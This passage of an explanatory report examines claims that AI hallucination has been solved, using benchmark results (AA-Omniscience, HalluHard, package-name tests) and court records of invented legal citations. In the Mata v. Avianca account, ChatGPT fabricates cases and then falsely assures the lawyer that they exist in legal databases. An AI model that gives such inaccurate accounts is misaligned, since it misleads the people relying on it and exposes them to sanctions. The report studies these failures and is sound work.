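| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 1 | 65% | 43 | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 1.1 | 68% | 46 | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 1.1 | 59% | 54 | 5% | 11% |

The errors per question are calculated, as are Carbon's accuracy and the errors per miss for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two Claude models.

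This is some of the best evidence for the companies' claims. In a year, the leading model's wrong answers fell from about 40 per 100 questions to 5, and its correct answers rose from 53 to 59. Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself, chose questions that models found difficult and gave the models no search tool. The change of version probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was, because most models score lower on the new questions. Training on leaked questions probably doesn't explain the improvement, since Artificial Analysis had withheld 90% of the original set and removed the rest before testing Carbon.

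When Carbon answered, it was wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 43% for Gemini 3 Pro. Abstaining at random would not have changed that rate, so Carbon must be much better at abstaining on questions it would get wrong.

Carbon still failed to give a fully correct answer to 41 of every 100 questions, and it declined or only partly answered about 37 of those 41. Developers have not all made the same progress. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose Fable, while one who looked only at errors per miss would prefer Gemini 4 Argon, which had a rate of 4% and was released by Google shortly before Carbon.

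Argon has a low hallucination rate, but it answered fewer questions correctly than Carbon. Artificial Analysis does not list Argon among the three models with the highest indexes, so it scored no more than 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that puts its accuracy at 48% or less. Carbon therefore answered at least ten more of every 100 questions correctly, but made a few more errors. A student revising for an exam might accept those errors to get more correct answers, while a pharmacist checking doses might prefer Argon.

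### Figures that cannot be right

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes that rate to Artificial Analysis, but Artificial Analysis lists 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. Voss has probably given Carbon the figure for Argon. The 4.2% could instead be Carbon's errors per question, but the published scores put that figure between 4.3% and 4.8%, allowing for rounding. OpenAI's launch figure for Astra was also 4.2%, but it came from a different test, so the match does not show that the two models are equally reliable.

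Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the highest index, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate. The article also argues that a score of only 54 out of 100 shows that the best models are far from consistently reliable. The index alone can't show this, because a model that got 77% right and 23% wrong would score 54, and so would one that got 54% right and declined the rest. A user could trust the second model's answers much more, since none of them would be wrong.

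Many mistakes come from treating errors per miss as errors per question. Errors per miss is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, and reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for one model. Under that definition, right and wrong answers would add up to 142%. Voss similarly writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions, but in April Artificial Analysis listed 22% as errors per miss for one version of Grok 4.20.

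A surprising figure can also be a data error. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which had scored 48% four months earlier. Its accuracy was 36%, so a true rate of 0% would have given it an index of 36, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The listed 0% more likely meant that the result was missing.

### Recall, summaries and long answers

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, are recall tests, in which the model has to answer from memory. Each question has one short answer, so grading is fairly simple. The result depends heavily on how obscure the facts are and on whether the model may decline to answer.

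Vectara, a company that sells search and retrieval software, publishes a leaderboard based on summaries. It gives each model a document to summarise, and a program trained for the purpose checks whether the document supports the summary. The document contains all the facts the model needs, so a model can do well without knowing the subject. The test detects intrinsic hallucinations and unsupported additions, but not mistakes copied from the document.

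LongFact asks for long answers about people, events, concepts and other subjects. Its developers use a language model to split each answer into separate claims and check them with a search engine. The resulting error rate is the share of claims that are false, which is usually much smaller than the share of answers that contain a false claim. If an answer contains 40 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. A model can lower its error rate by padding the answer with well-known facts, or by writing less.

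A rate below 1% on one of these tests is weak evidence of a low rate on the others. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* took its figure from Vectara's leaderboard in October 2025. The figure means that the checker found unsupported content in fewer than one summary in a hundred. If the same model were asked about an obscure court case from memory, it would have no document to copy from.

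Gemini 2.5 Flash illustrates the gap. Voss gives its rate on Vectara's leaderboard as 3.3% in July 2026, a figure that needs checking given the mistake about Carbon. On AA-Omniscience, it gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. No model exceeded 39% accuracy when the benchmark launched, so Gemini 2.5 Flash must have answered more than half of all questions wrong. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

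Progress can also differ between tests. FACTS, a group of benchmarks from Google DeepMind (2025), separately scores recall, search, faithfulness to a supplied document and answers to questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search questions and 35% lower on the recall questions. A company could truthfully announce either reduction. The highest overall score, Gemini 3 Pro's, was only 68.8%.

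All of these tests send the model a single request. In long conversations, which the HalluHard benchmark covers, an early mistake can spread to later answers.

### Settings that move a rate

A rate measured without search will probably overstate how often a search assistant invents facts, but it doesn't measure how often the assistant misreports what it finds. Memory still matters when search is available. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and answer from irrelevant pages.

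More reasoning does not always improve the score. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* scored Astra at 44 with high effort and 43 with extra-high effort. Small version changes can matter more. The two versions of Grok 4.20 listed in April had hallucination rates of 17% and 22%. Artificial Analysis also tested Claude Fable with its fallback switched on, so Fable's scores can include another Claude model's answers.

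The result depends on both the instructions and the questions in the test. AA-Omniscience tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which few people do when they ask a chatbot something. A model that abstains only when told to would do better on the test than in ordinary use. Rankings also vary by subject. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so a law firm and a hospital could each have had good reason to ignore the overall ranking.

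### The grader's own mistakes

A language model grades the answers on AA-Omniscience, and it can make mistakes. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives they tried. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grader then in use, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, again citing strong agreement with human judgment. Neither account includes an error rate for the grader. The August update also changed the graders of two other tests. Most models' scores on the company's overall Intelligence Index moved by less than a point, although one gained 2.7 points. AA-Omniscience is only part of that index, so its hallucination rate could have changed more.

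Some of the original grading instructions are hard to reconcile. They require a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, but they accept a height of 1.75 metres where the reference is 1.73. They have a separate grade for accurate but incomplete answers, yet they mark "1.5" as incorrect because it is incomplete, where the full software version number is 1.5.0. They also count a response as unattempted if the model says it doesn't know and then suggests two possible names, which favours models that hedge before guessing.

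Grading mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, this would add about 1 false error per 100 questions to a total of 40, which hardly changes the result. For Carbon, it would also add about 1, but to a total of under 5, so roughly a quarter of the apparent hallucinations would be grading mistakes. A grader that accepts wrong answers would instead hide real errors.

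Faulty reference answers have the same effect, and selecting difficult questions can make such errors more common. When a reference answer is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong, and the question looks hard enough to keep. Artificial Analysis corrected some questions for version 1.1, but a test on which the best model gets under 5% wrong needs a very accurate answer key. Before treating a difference of a point or two as real, readers should look for evidence that people rechecked a sample of the answers the grader marked wrong and some it marked right.

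## Testing the claim on rare facts and longer conversations

Even on a perfectly graded test, the average error rate can fall while the rate on rare facts stays the same. Suppose a system gets 0.5% of common queries and 40% of rare ones wrong, and 2% of all queries are rare. Its overall error rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 1.3%, and the rare queries cause 62% of the errors.

If the developer then halves the error rate on common facts, the overall rate falls to just over 1.0%. If it removed every error on common facts, it could advertise a rate of 0.8%. In both cases, people who ask about rare facts would still get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

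A random sample of real queries doesn't show this clearly because it contains few rare ones. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20, and a measured rate of 40% on those would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. With 300 rare queries the margin would be about 5.5 points, but a tester would have to select them deliberately.

### Sorting questions by popularity

The tester first needs a measure of how often a fact appears in text or how often people look it up. Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers use substitutes. Some count the statements about a subject in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and others count monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Both measure the subject's popularity, not the particular fact's, so an obscure fact about Einstein would count as popular.

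Next, the tester has to decide where the long tail begins. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark of texts about rare subjects, notes that researchers have no widely accepted definition. It ranks 20,000 entities of one type, such as artists, by their number of Wikidata statements. The top 20%, which account for 80% of the statements, are the head, and the rest are the long tail. *CommonWhy* (2026), a set of "why" questions that call for common sense about particular entities, splits its questions in half by popularity, so the less popular half may include subjects that many people have heard of. An error rate for "rare facts" is hard to interpret unless the tester says where the line was drawn.

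The tester then draws enough questions from each group and reports each group's rate, with abstentions shown separately. The questions should otherwise be alike across groups. CommonWhy builds both halves from the same commonsense rules so that the rare questions don't also require harder reasoning. Anyone who wants an overall figure can weight the group rates by how often users ask each kind of question.

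The tester should also write new questions after the model's training has ended, because the training data may contain published questions and their answers. In a test of memory, the facts should be older than the end of training. A model without search cannot know about later events, so questions about them test only whether it abstains.

People can run a small version of this test on subjects they know well. Martin Monperrus, a professor, checked what models said about him against his own biography. GPT-5.1 stated two incorrect facts, while Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano stated none. A Qwen model replied that no widely recognised figure had that name. But gpt-5-nano did worse than any other model on the much larger HalluHard test described below, so a single biography can reveal mistakes but isn't enough to rank models.

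### What popularity studies have found

It is well established that older models make more errors on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) that accuracy on a question rises with the number of relevant documents in the pretraining data. Mallen and colleagues built the PopQA question set in 2023 and found a similar relationship between accuracy and Wikipedia page views. Sun and colleagues divided the subjects in their Head-to-Tail benchmark into popular, middling and rare groups, and accuracy fell from each group to the next.

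Newer models show the same pattern on some tests. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports what share of the facts in long answers the available evidence supported. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. The smaller models in the study scored lower at every level of popularity.

Some of that gap may come from the checking. Less has been written about rare subjects, so a checker can fail to find support for a true statement. Scores for the two smaller models on rare entities in English rose when the researchers expanded the evidence to include Wikipedia search results and linked pages.

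*Beyond Questions* (2026) complicates the pattern by measuring both precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, and recall, the share of the known facts that it states. GPT-5.4 stated more of the known facts about the most popular group of entities than about the least popular (recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47), but a larger share of its statements about them was wrong (precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62). DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose, with precision going from 0.37 to 0.48.

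The result for GPT-5.4 is consistent with the model making fewer claims when it has little information. But 31% of its statements about the least popular entities were still wrong, so the result doesn't show that it is reliable on rare subjects. The most popular group probably contained few household names, because it was drawn from a random sample of mostly obscure entities.

CommonWhy found almost no difference in one headline score, with OpenAI's o3 correctly answering 67.9% of the questions about less popular entities and 68.5% of the others. But CommonWhy also checked the individual facts in the models' explanations and found that even logically correct answers often contained invented ones, which a grader who looks only at the conclusion will miss. These invented facts were more common in answers about rare entities.

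*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) disputes the use of a subject's popularity to predict hallucination. It separates two kinds of error made by Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. In association errors, the model draws on real associations with the subject but reaches a wrong answer. In unconnected errors, the answer has little to do with anything the model has learned about the subject. Association errors rose from 1% of responses about the least viewed subjects to 14% of those about the most viewed, while unconnected errors fell from 94% to 34%.

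Those figures weaken the objection to the earlier work. Counting both kinds of error, Llama's error rate fell from 95% on the least viewed subjects to 48% on the most viewed, so popularity still predicted how often it was wrong. But the study is right that a subject's popularity doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is correct. People also ask about famous subjects far more often, so errors of association could make up a substantial share of the hallucinations users see.

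A model's confidence doesn't reliably identify the rare cases either. TailNLG found that models were less certain when processing text about long-tail entities, but *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that models could also be confidently wrong about rare facts. It examined wrong answers that two small models had given at least 95% probability, and measured how highly each model ranked the first piece of the correct answer among all possible continuations. For Mistral-7B, the median rank was 6 on common facts and 42 on rare ones. In about a third of the rare cases, the correct piece was not in the top 100.

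The gap affects what a developer can do about such errors. When the right answer ranks sixth, better training or a second attempt might produce it. When it ranks much lower, the model probably needs an outside source or has to abstain. The study selected only confident errors, so it does not show how common they are. Much larger models may also behave differently.

### How HalluHard checks a conversation

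Short factual questions are only part of what people ask chatbots, and many tests of longer answers use well-documented subjects. The GPT-5 family's error rate on LongFact fell to around 1% even without web search. With search, GPT-5-thinking answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of the answer key is probably wrong, so that is close to the highest score a model could get.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *HALLUHARD* to stay difficult. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. Most of the legal questions came from an earlier test of legal research tools. Half the research questions came from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with between 5 and 30, all published by 2023 so that the models could have seen them in training. The medical questions came from published guidelines,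 and the programming questions covered Python and the less widely used Scala, R and Elixir.

The model under test answers an opening question. A second model, in the role of the user, then writes two follow-up questions, one at a time, each based on the conversation so far, for a total of three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

A third model then breaks the answers into individual claims, and the judge searches the web for each cited source. Earlier automatic judges mostly read the short extracts shown in search results. HalluHard's judge opens the full text, including PDFs, and can search up to five times for one claim. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist as cited or does not fully support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge,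 although SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and checked up to five claims per answer. Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge checked them for software packages, functions and commands that do not exist. An answer with even one of these counted as a hallucination.

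| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The first three rows are shares of checked claims and the programming row is a share of answers, so the average combines two units. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasted the results with Jensen Huang's remark that AI no longer hallucinates, and reported that even the best configuration gave incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. The results do contradict Huang, but "incorrect" is too strong, because a true claim can still fail if the cited source doesn't fully support it or the citation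 gives the wrong year.

### What search fixes

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but Opus did slightly worse with search in programming, as did GPT-5.2-thinking in law. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported how often each of the judge's two checks failed.

| Model | Source not as cited | Content unsupported | Source as cited, content unsupported (calculated) |
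|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Opus's content errors fell by 54 percentage points and its reference errors by 32. The Decoder wrote that content errors fell much less than reference errors, which is true only in relative terms: content errors fell by 65% and reference errors by 82%.

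The published content figure is hard to interpret because a claim attached to a non-existent source usually fails both checks. Subtracting the first column from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cited a source correctly but misreported it. Search halved the share of these claims for Opus but barely reduced it for GPT-5.2-thinking, from 47% to 46%, so nearly all of its improvement on research questions came from citing real sources correctly.

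Fan and colleagues suggest that this disparity has to do with what a model can read. Paper titles appear widely online, but the details are often only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, so Claude's lower rate may be partly because its sources were easier to read.

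This also changes how much a quick check can catch. Checking that each source exists as cited would have caught about a quarter of the hallucinations that Opus still produced with search, and about an eighth of GPT-5.2-thinking's.

### Why half-known subjects draw more invention

A high rate on obscure research papers could mean that models invent answers whenever they lack knowledge. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, some about real but little-known things and others about things that do not exist. For art and research, they used the same templates for both kinds of question. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", by an artist the researchers made up.

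Models were more likely to abstain on the fictitious items and more likely to hallucinate on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contains no consistent trace of a fictitious work but a little about an obscure one. They also asked models for the digital identifier of a real medical paper with six citations. A model's training data may include the paper's title in a few reference lists, enough for the model to treat the question as answerable even if it hasn't learned the identifier. A guess about a real paper also has some chance of being right, which may make a model more likely to guess if its training rewarded guessing.

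This is a hypothesis, since the experiment did not measure what the training data contained. Fictitious names such as "Port-Lys" and "Mount Everbriar", which also appeared in the questions, may sound wrong, and this could make a model answer more cautiously than it would for a real but obscure name. Each group had only 50 questions, enough to detect a large gap but not to measure it precisely. The wide range of results on made-up species names also showed that not every model recognises fiction.

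A developer that tests a model only with questions about invented people and places may overestimate how reliably it declines to answer when it doesn't know. A harder test would include questions about real minor officials, little-cited papers and local artists, with answers that somebody has checked.

Extra reasoning helped some models in this middle ground. GPT-5.2-thinking declined to answer significantly more often than the version without reasoning, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models did so less often when they reasoned. In HalluHard's legal conversations, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell again to 25.7% at high. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

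### Errors that return in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The model receives the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own mistakes. If it invents a case in its first answer, that case looks much like any other text in the conversation, and the model may elaborate on it when the user asks a follow-up question.

The researchers counted how many incorrect references from the first turn of the research conversations reappeared in later turns. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166, or 20%, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4%. Most of the seven models in this count repeated fewer than one in ten.

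Direct repetition therefore probably explains only part of the rise. An early error can also cause later ones without being repeated word for word, and follow-up questions may be harder because they ask for more detail. A tester could separate these causes by correcting the first answer, asking the same follow-ups and comparing the results. If the rate still rose after the correction, the questions would be the cause.

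In programming conversations, by contrast, later turns had fewer hallucinations. These conversations tended to begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up. A test of single questions could therefore understate the errors in a long legal consultation and overstate those in a long debugging session.

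### How far the HalluHard rates apply

Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the answers an ordinary user gets contain errors. The instruction to cite sources also makes the test harder for a model without search, which has to recall each reference from memory. Opus 4.5's 60% rate is better evidence of the danger of asking for citations without search than of how the model performs in everyday conversation.

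The judge is another source of uncertainty. Two postgraduate students independently labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge's decisions matched their consensus 97% of the time on references and 88% of the time on content, while the students agreed with each other on 93% of the content decisions. If the judge was wrong about content 12% of the time and always erred in the same direction, Opus's content-failure rate with search could be as low as 17% or as high as 42%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the true rate is probably closer to the published 29.5%. The sample contained no legal or medical answers, and the judge ran on GPT-5-mini, which was also one of the models tested.

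All the models in the study date from August to December 2025, so the results don't measure how often newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon would fail. Within those few months, OpenAI's average hallucination rate without search fell from 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The researchers have released the questions and code, so a developer that claims to have solved hallucination could test its current model on them.

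Other evidence suggests that progress has been slower on some obscure details than on AA-Omniscience. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted how often five models named software packages that do not exist. These errors are a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. The share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in a comparable earlier study, also invented 3.6%. The five models included small, cheap ones as well as larger ones, so the results don't show the best each company could do.

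The same study shows how abstention can change a ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest hallucination rate per package name but the lowest per response, at 2.15%, because it refused 31.5% of the requests. Among the requests it answered, the rate was about 3.1%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.4% across all responses, which was the highest in the study.

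## Checking the claim against court filings and other professional work

Courts have built up an unusually full public record of what happens when people rely on a model's citations at work. Opposing lawyers have their own reasons to look up the cases a brief cites, whereas anyone who runs a test like HalluHard has to arrange for somebody to check the sources. A judge who finds an invented case often publishes a decision about it.

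### One invented case, from prompt to sanction

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what Schwartz did next.

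The research service at Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal decisions, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then told it to "provide case law in support" and later to "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made up the cases it gave him. Castel quotes no prompt from this research in which Schwartz asked whether such cases existed.

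One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 federal appeals decision. Its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, gives a volume and page in a series of published decisions, but that page belongs to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Schwartz knew of free websites for looking up citations. He searched for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, although Castel could not tell whether he did so before filing the brief or several weeks later. The failed search was a sign that the case was fake, but Schwartz testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to get, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case.

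Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers looked up the cited cases and told the court on 15 March that they could not find most of them. They listed seven of the missing cases and said that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. The court also searched, could not find several of the cases, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He submitted extracts that ChatGPT had written.

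Even without a legal database, a careful reader could have become suspicious of the *Varghese* extract. It begins with a claim over one man's death, turns to another man whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. It also cites real decisions for points they do not support. One of them, *In re Rimstat*, concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss how bankruptcy affects other lawsuits. Checking only that each case existed would have caught *Varghese* but missed the miscited decisions.

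Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two major legal databases. This gave him no independent evidence, because the answer came from the same chatbot that had made up the case.

In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply. He did not specify the version of ChatGPT in his findings, but the lawyers filed the brief before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the case is weak evidence about current models.

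Castel attached a copy of *Varghese* to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis loaded its text into their databases, with links to the cases it cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed it within a few days. Until then, a tool that searched either database could have retrieved a real document containing an invented case.

### Barristers, prosecutors and judges

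Schwartz was working outside his field with a poor research subscription, but later cases suggest that lawyers with more expertise and money make the same mistake. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on several of them, including a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in the High Court in England. In that dispute, a barrister, or courtroom lawyer, based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. The judge warned of the dangers of relying on unverified AI output.

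A lawyer can get an invented case from an internet search without opening a chatbot. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory.

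Judges, who would normally catch such errors, have also made them. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that temporarily blocked state restrictions on teaching about diversity. The order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, misidentified the parties, misquoted the legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool, but described the errors as clerical. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, reports that an appeals court set aside a later injunction in October 2026 and ordered the case transferred to another judge. Dechert also describes an Oklahoma judge who drafted an order citing two non-existent cases and told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research.

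### What Charlotin's database counts

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI. His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally leaves out mere allegations, but he uses his judgment to include some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. He does not try to count every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

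The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. According to Vaquill (2026), its page listed 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave a total of 2,334 on 23 November.

Reporters can easily confuse the worldwide total with the American one. On 4 June, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 cases worldwide, while UNC Law Library counted 1,058 American cases in it at the start of that month.

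The total also depends on who is counting. By 5 June, Lexis had flagged 889 American decisions for suspected AI citations, and Westlaw had flagged 797. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The Bureau's count includes undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools, not all of which involve an invented fact. In one case, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into the statement most likely to make a judge cry.

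None of these totals is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Roughly speaking, the number of recorded cases is the product of four things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an uncaught false citation × share in which somebody notices × share that a judge describes and a compiler finds

Suppose courts receive 100,000 AI-assisted filings, and 1% contain a false citation. If somebody notices half of these, and half of those noticed reach the database, the database would gain 250 cases. If the number of AI-assisted filings then doubled and the error rate halved, it would gain another 250, even though the models had improved a great deal.

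Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* shows how hard it is to count AI-assisted filings. Its researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their estimates using filings from Charlotin's database, where invented citations had already revealed the use of AI.

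### Whether the number of cases is falling

Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He mainly credits better models and tools. Use of AI in legal work seems to have risen over the same period. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while cases fell, false citations probably became less common in AI-assisted filings, unless courts also became less likely to notice or report them.

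The latest figure will probably rise, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but he counted only 117 decisions from the quarter up to that date, so at least 33 of the new entries must be older. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, which would reduce the number of cases even if the models had not improved.

Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker, so he stands to gain if people think the problem is large. Yet he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His view is more persuasive because it goes against his interest, but he can count only the errors that courts report. UNC Law Library notes the same limit in its own survey of the decisions.

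The database is enough to refute a general claim such as Jensen Huang's "no longer hallucinating", but it is much weaker evidence against a claim about a particular new model. Social Science Space found no model identified in most of the incidents recorded up to December 2025, although those named included ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people responsible had most often used chatbots. A decision published this autumn may concern a brief written months earlier with a free chatbot, so a developer could fairly object that the case did not involve its best model.

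Some kinds of error are also more likely to reach the database than others. The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as misdescribed real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Invented cases are the easiest to notice, because a search for them finds nothing. When HalluHard's judge opened the sources, it found that most of the errors models still made with search were misreports of real sources, so the court record probably understates this kind of error. If models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, recorded errors could fall faster than actual errors.

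### Measuring a rate in legal drafting

To measure a rate, a tester has to count the good citations as well as the bad ones. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the models behind free ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations against CourtListener, a free collection of court records, and Westlaw.

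The early GPT-4o models did much better than the GPT-3.5 models, but GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, hallucinated 6.57% of the time, a statistically significant step backwards. At the models' average of about ten citations per draft, GPT-5.1's rate would mean about two false citations in every three drafts, and newer models tend to cite more cases than older ones.

This doesn't contradict Charlotin's view that models have improved. Liu and colleagues tested only free models, none newer than 2025, while his quarterly count fell during 2026 and includes people who used paid models and legal tools. But free models matter here because about 60% of the American cases in his database come from people who represent themselves and may be unable to afford anything else.

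### Legal tools sold as "hallucination-free"

Legal publishers offered their own AI tools as a safer alternative to chatbots. The tools retrieve cases and statutes from the publisher's own collection. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) quotes LexisNexis marketing that promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext wrote that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and bought Casetext in 2023, said retrieval in one Westlaw tool reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

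Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, the published version of the same study. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them in advance, which made it harder to drop inconvenient questions after seeing the answers. They put the questions to three legal tools and GPT-4, and read the answers themselves. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave no citation for an otherwise factual claim.

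| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 40% |

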